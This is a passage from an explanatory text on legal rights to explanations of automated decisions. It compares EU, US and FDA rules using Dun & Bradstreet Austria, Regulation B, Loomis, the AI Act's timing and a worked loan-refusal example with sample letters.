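The leading European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

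The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her data the company used and how. The company must provide it even if the system is complex.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving CK much more, including the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result. But the Court of Justice said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a court could instead accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

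Brown and colleagues tested this kind of contrast explanation on clinicians. It has the same weakness here, because the change it describes may not make the person a safer borrower. Several other changes might have reversed the decision, and the company chooses which to mention.

American lenders have to provide less, but the rule is more definite. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires a specific statement of the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal, as WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements* quotes it. A lender must name the factors it actually used, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. The rule's official commentary gives the age of a car as an example. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or failed to meet its internal standards.

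However, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An applicant in Chicago might therefore get only a short list of factors, while one in Vienna could learn what would have changed the result.

The DSA requires the service to state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means to find the content or make its decision, which law or term of service the content broke and why, and how to appeal. A message that reads only "This post violates our community standards" does not meet these requirements.

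All of these laws require the real reason, so a plausible reason that a language model writes after the event satisfies them only if it is also true.

### When the method is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it could not tell CK more without revealing a trade secret. The Court ruled that the company must show the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because it denied access without weighing those interests in each case. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's personal data.

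So a company can sometimes withhold part of an explanation from the customer, but it can't be the only judge of whether to do so. When a reason is kept secret, someone else needs to see it on the customer's behalf, and this requirement provides that person.

American courts have accepted more secrecy in criminal sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard an appeal from Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Loomis could see the scores, but the tool's maker treated the weight given to each factor as a trade secret, so neither he nor the judge knew how the scores had been calculated. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process.

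The court rejected his argument because he could check the information that went into the scores, which came from his own answers and public records, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the scores. It also required reports that contain COMPAS scores to carry written cautions, including one that the company has kept the weights secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

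The weak point in this reasoning is that correct inputs don't guarantee a sensible result. The pneumonia model described earlier gave the wrong result even when a patient's asthma was recorded correctly. A defendant who can check only the inputs can't find such an error. The cautions are also hard to act on, because they advise judges to be careful with a score but don't indicate how wrong it might be. Defendants can check more than the inputs in the Public Safety Assessment used in Dane County, because its scoring formula is public.

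### When the reason is due

Under the DSA, the user must receive the statement of reasons by the time the restriction begins, without having to ask for it. Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender can either include its reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. If the applicant asks, the lender must answer within 30 days of the request.

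Under the GDPR, a company that makes solely automated decisions with significant effects has to tell people so when it collects their data, and give them general information about the logic. If someone then asks about their own case, the company has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. Article 86 of the AI Act sets no deadline for replying.

Probably few people can use Article 86 yet, also because of timing. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

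The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The exemption, read literally, covers the whole Act, including the right to an explanation. A bank that doesn't change its present credit model could argue that it will have no duty to explain its decisions under Article 86 even in 2028. No court has settled the point, so an applicant currently has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

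Enforcement is also uneven. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in mid-2026 that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise AI systems.

In the United States, the law on lending has stayed the same, but the official guidance on algorithms has been withdrawn. In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders have to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender that can't do so may break the law by using the model at all, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022). In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick reasons from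 its sample form if those were not the real ones.

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. Lenders can no longer cite them as the bureau's view and may expect less enforcement. But ECOA and Regulation B still require specific reasons, with no exception for complex models, so a lender that deploys a model it can't explain takes the same legal risk as before.

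### Alarms that leave no time for reasons

US law exempts some medical software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can check the basis for its recommendations, but it doesn't require developers to explain them. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets this exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026. Like other FDA guidance, it describes the agency's thinking and does not bind developers.

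To qualify, the software must meet four criteria. It must work with medical information, it must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must support a clinician's decision without replacing it. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* gives the fourth criterion as the clinician being able to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state its intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Most of this information is the same for every patient, so to judge a particular recommendation, a clinician also needs to know which facts about the patient led to it.

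Software that explains its output can still be regulated as a device if clinicians have no time to read the explanation. The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion. The new version moves this point to the fourth, because such software may not allow an independent review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach is unchanged. The training organisation CITI Program notes that alarms for stroke and sepsis remain devices. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes another example from the guidance, software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The ward model that Brown and colleagues used would probably count as a device for the same reason, however good its explanations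 were.

The boundary is still vague. Covington notes that the FDA has not said when a decision becomes time-critical, and National Law Review adds that the agency will consider how automated the software is. A developer who is unsure should assume that an alert meant to prompt action within minutes or hours is a device.

The rule fits the evidence on checking. The FDA can leave more of the judgment to clinicians who have time to examine the reasons, but when they don't, the safeguard has to be an evaluation of the software beforehand. That requirement is close to London's standard for opaque medical AI.

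### One loan application

Suppose Ana applies to her bank for a loan of 10,000 euros or dollars, depending on where she lives. The bank's own model scores her below the cut-off, and the loan officer's screen shows "High risk: decline". The officer, who almost always follows these flags, writes to tell her that the bank can't offer her a loan at present, but neither of them knows why she was rejected.

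| Law | Does it apply? | What the bank owes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, since the flag in effect decides | Which data it used and how, plus human review and a chance to contest | General information in advance, her own case within a month of a request |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Doubtful before December 2027, and perhaps later if the model stays the same | The model's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no fixed deadline |
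| AI Act, Article 14 | Not yet | To Ana, nothing directly; the officer must be able to interpret and override the flag | From December 2027, subject to the exemption for existing systems |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Yes, if she applied in the United States | The principal reasons for the refusal | With the notice of refusal, or within 30 days of a request |

The bank's letter satisfies none of the laws that apply. The DSA would apply only if the bank also ran a customer forum and deleted her complaint from it. Neither the FDA's guidance, which concerns hospitals, nor *Loomis*, which concerns criminal courts, covers the letter.

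Before it can write a better letter, the bank has to find out what the model reacted to. Suppose it establishes that two things lowered Ana's score most: her credit card balances, at 85% of their limits, and the four months she has spent in her current job. In the United States, a brief statement would do:

> We refused your application mainly because of the proportion of your card balances to your credit limits and your length of employment.

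If the bank took the card balances from a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. In the EU, a reply to Ana's request might read:

> We based our decision mainly on an automated score, calculated from your income, debts, card balances and time in your current job. Your card balances (85% of your limits) and your four months in the job lowered the score most. If your balances had been below 50% of your limits and everything else the same, we would have approved the loan. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision. You can also correct any of these figures or tell us something that the score leaves out.

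The second message is more useful, and US law allows an American bank to send it. Either message is lawful only if it is accurate. Explanation methods can disagree about which factors mattered, as the two lists shown to intensive care clinicians did, so the bank should test its method on cases where it already knows which factors determined the score. If it can't identify the factors reliably, it needs a simpler model. It should find this out before buying or launching the system, because it can't add accurate reasons later to a model that nobody can interpret.

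The officer also needs the reasons. A human review means little if the reviewer sees only the same flag again.

### Whether a legal explanation helps

One objection to these laws is that companies can comply without helping people understand the decision. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting sounded like an explanation but explained nothing. "Length of employment" is a lawful reason in the United States, but it doesn't tell Ana whether a fifth month in her job would have been enough. If empty reasons work as they did at the photocopier, they may even do harm by leading people to accept refusals they would otherwise have challenged.

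Enforcing the right can also be slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and the decision became final. The authority responsible for enforcing it then refused to act because it thought the company had already told her enough. More than five years passed before the Court of Justice explained what she should have received.

The reply is that these explanations are meant to let people contest a decision, which doesn't require a full understanding of the model. The Court of Justice said the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to give people the reasons they need to state their view and challenge the result. Contestability is also part of Vredenburgh's moral case for such a right. Even a terse reason can help people contest a decision. If Ana has been in her job for 12 years and the bank cites "length of employment", she can tell that it has made a mistake. If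 it cites card balances that belong to someone with a similar name, she will recognise that too.

An invented example shows how much giving reasons could matter. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them because of a factual mistake. Without reasons, 4% of applicants appeal, whether or not there was a mistake, so the bank receives 40 appeals and can correct two mistakes. Now suppose the bank gives reasons, and half of the people with a mistake in their file recognise it and appeal, while everyone else still appeals at the 4% rate. The bank then receives 64 appeals and can correct 26 mistakes. It has 60% more appeals to read, but the share that involve a mistake rises from 5% to about 41%.

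This defence covers only mistakes that the applicant can see. Ana can tell that a figure is wrong, but she can't tell from her letter that the model treats people in her district unfairly, or that it has learned a false pattern like the one about asthma. Finding those errors requires comparing many cases, which is work for an auditor or a regulator. An appeal also achieves nothing if the person who reads it has no authority to change the decision.

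Before a court reviews its refusal letters, a bank can test whether they help applicants find and challenge mistakes. It can give volunteers a made-up applicant's file and a refusal letter, base some of the refusals on a planted mistake, and count how many volunteers find the mistake and know how to challenge it. If these volunteers do no better than others whose letter gives no reason, the bank needs to rewrite the letter, even if its lawyers have approved it.
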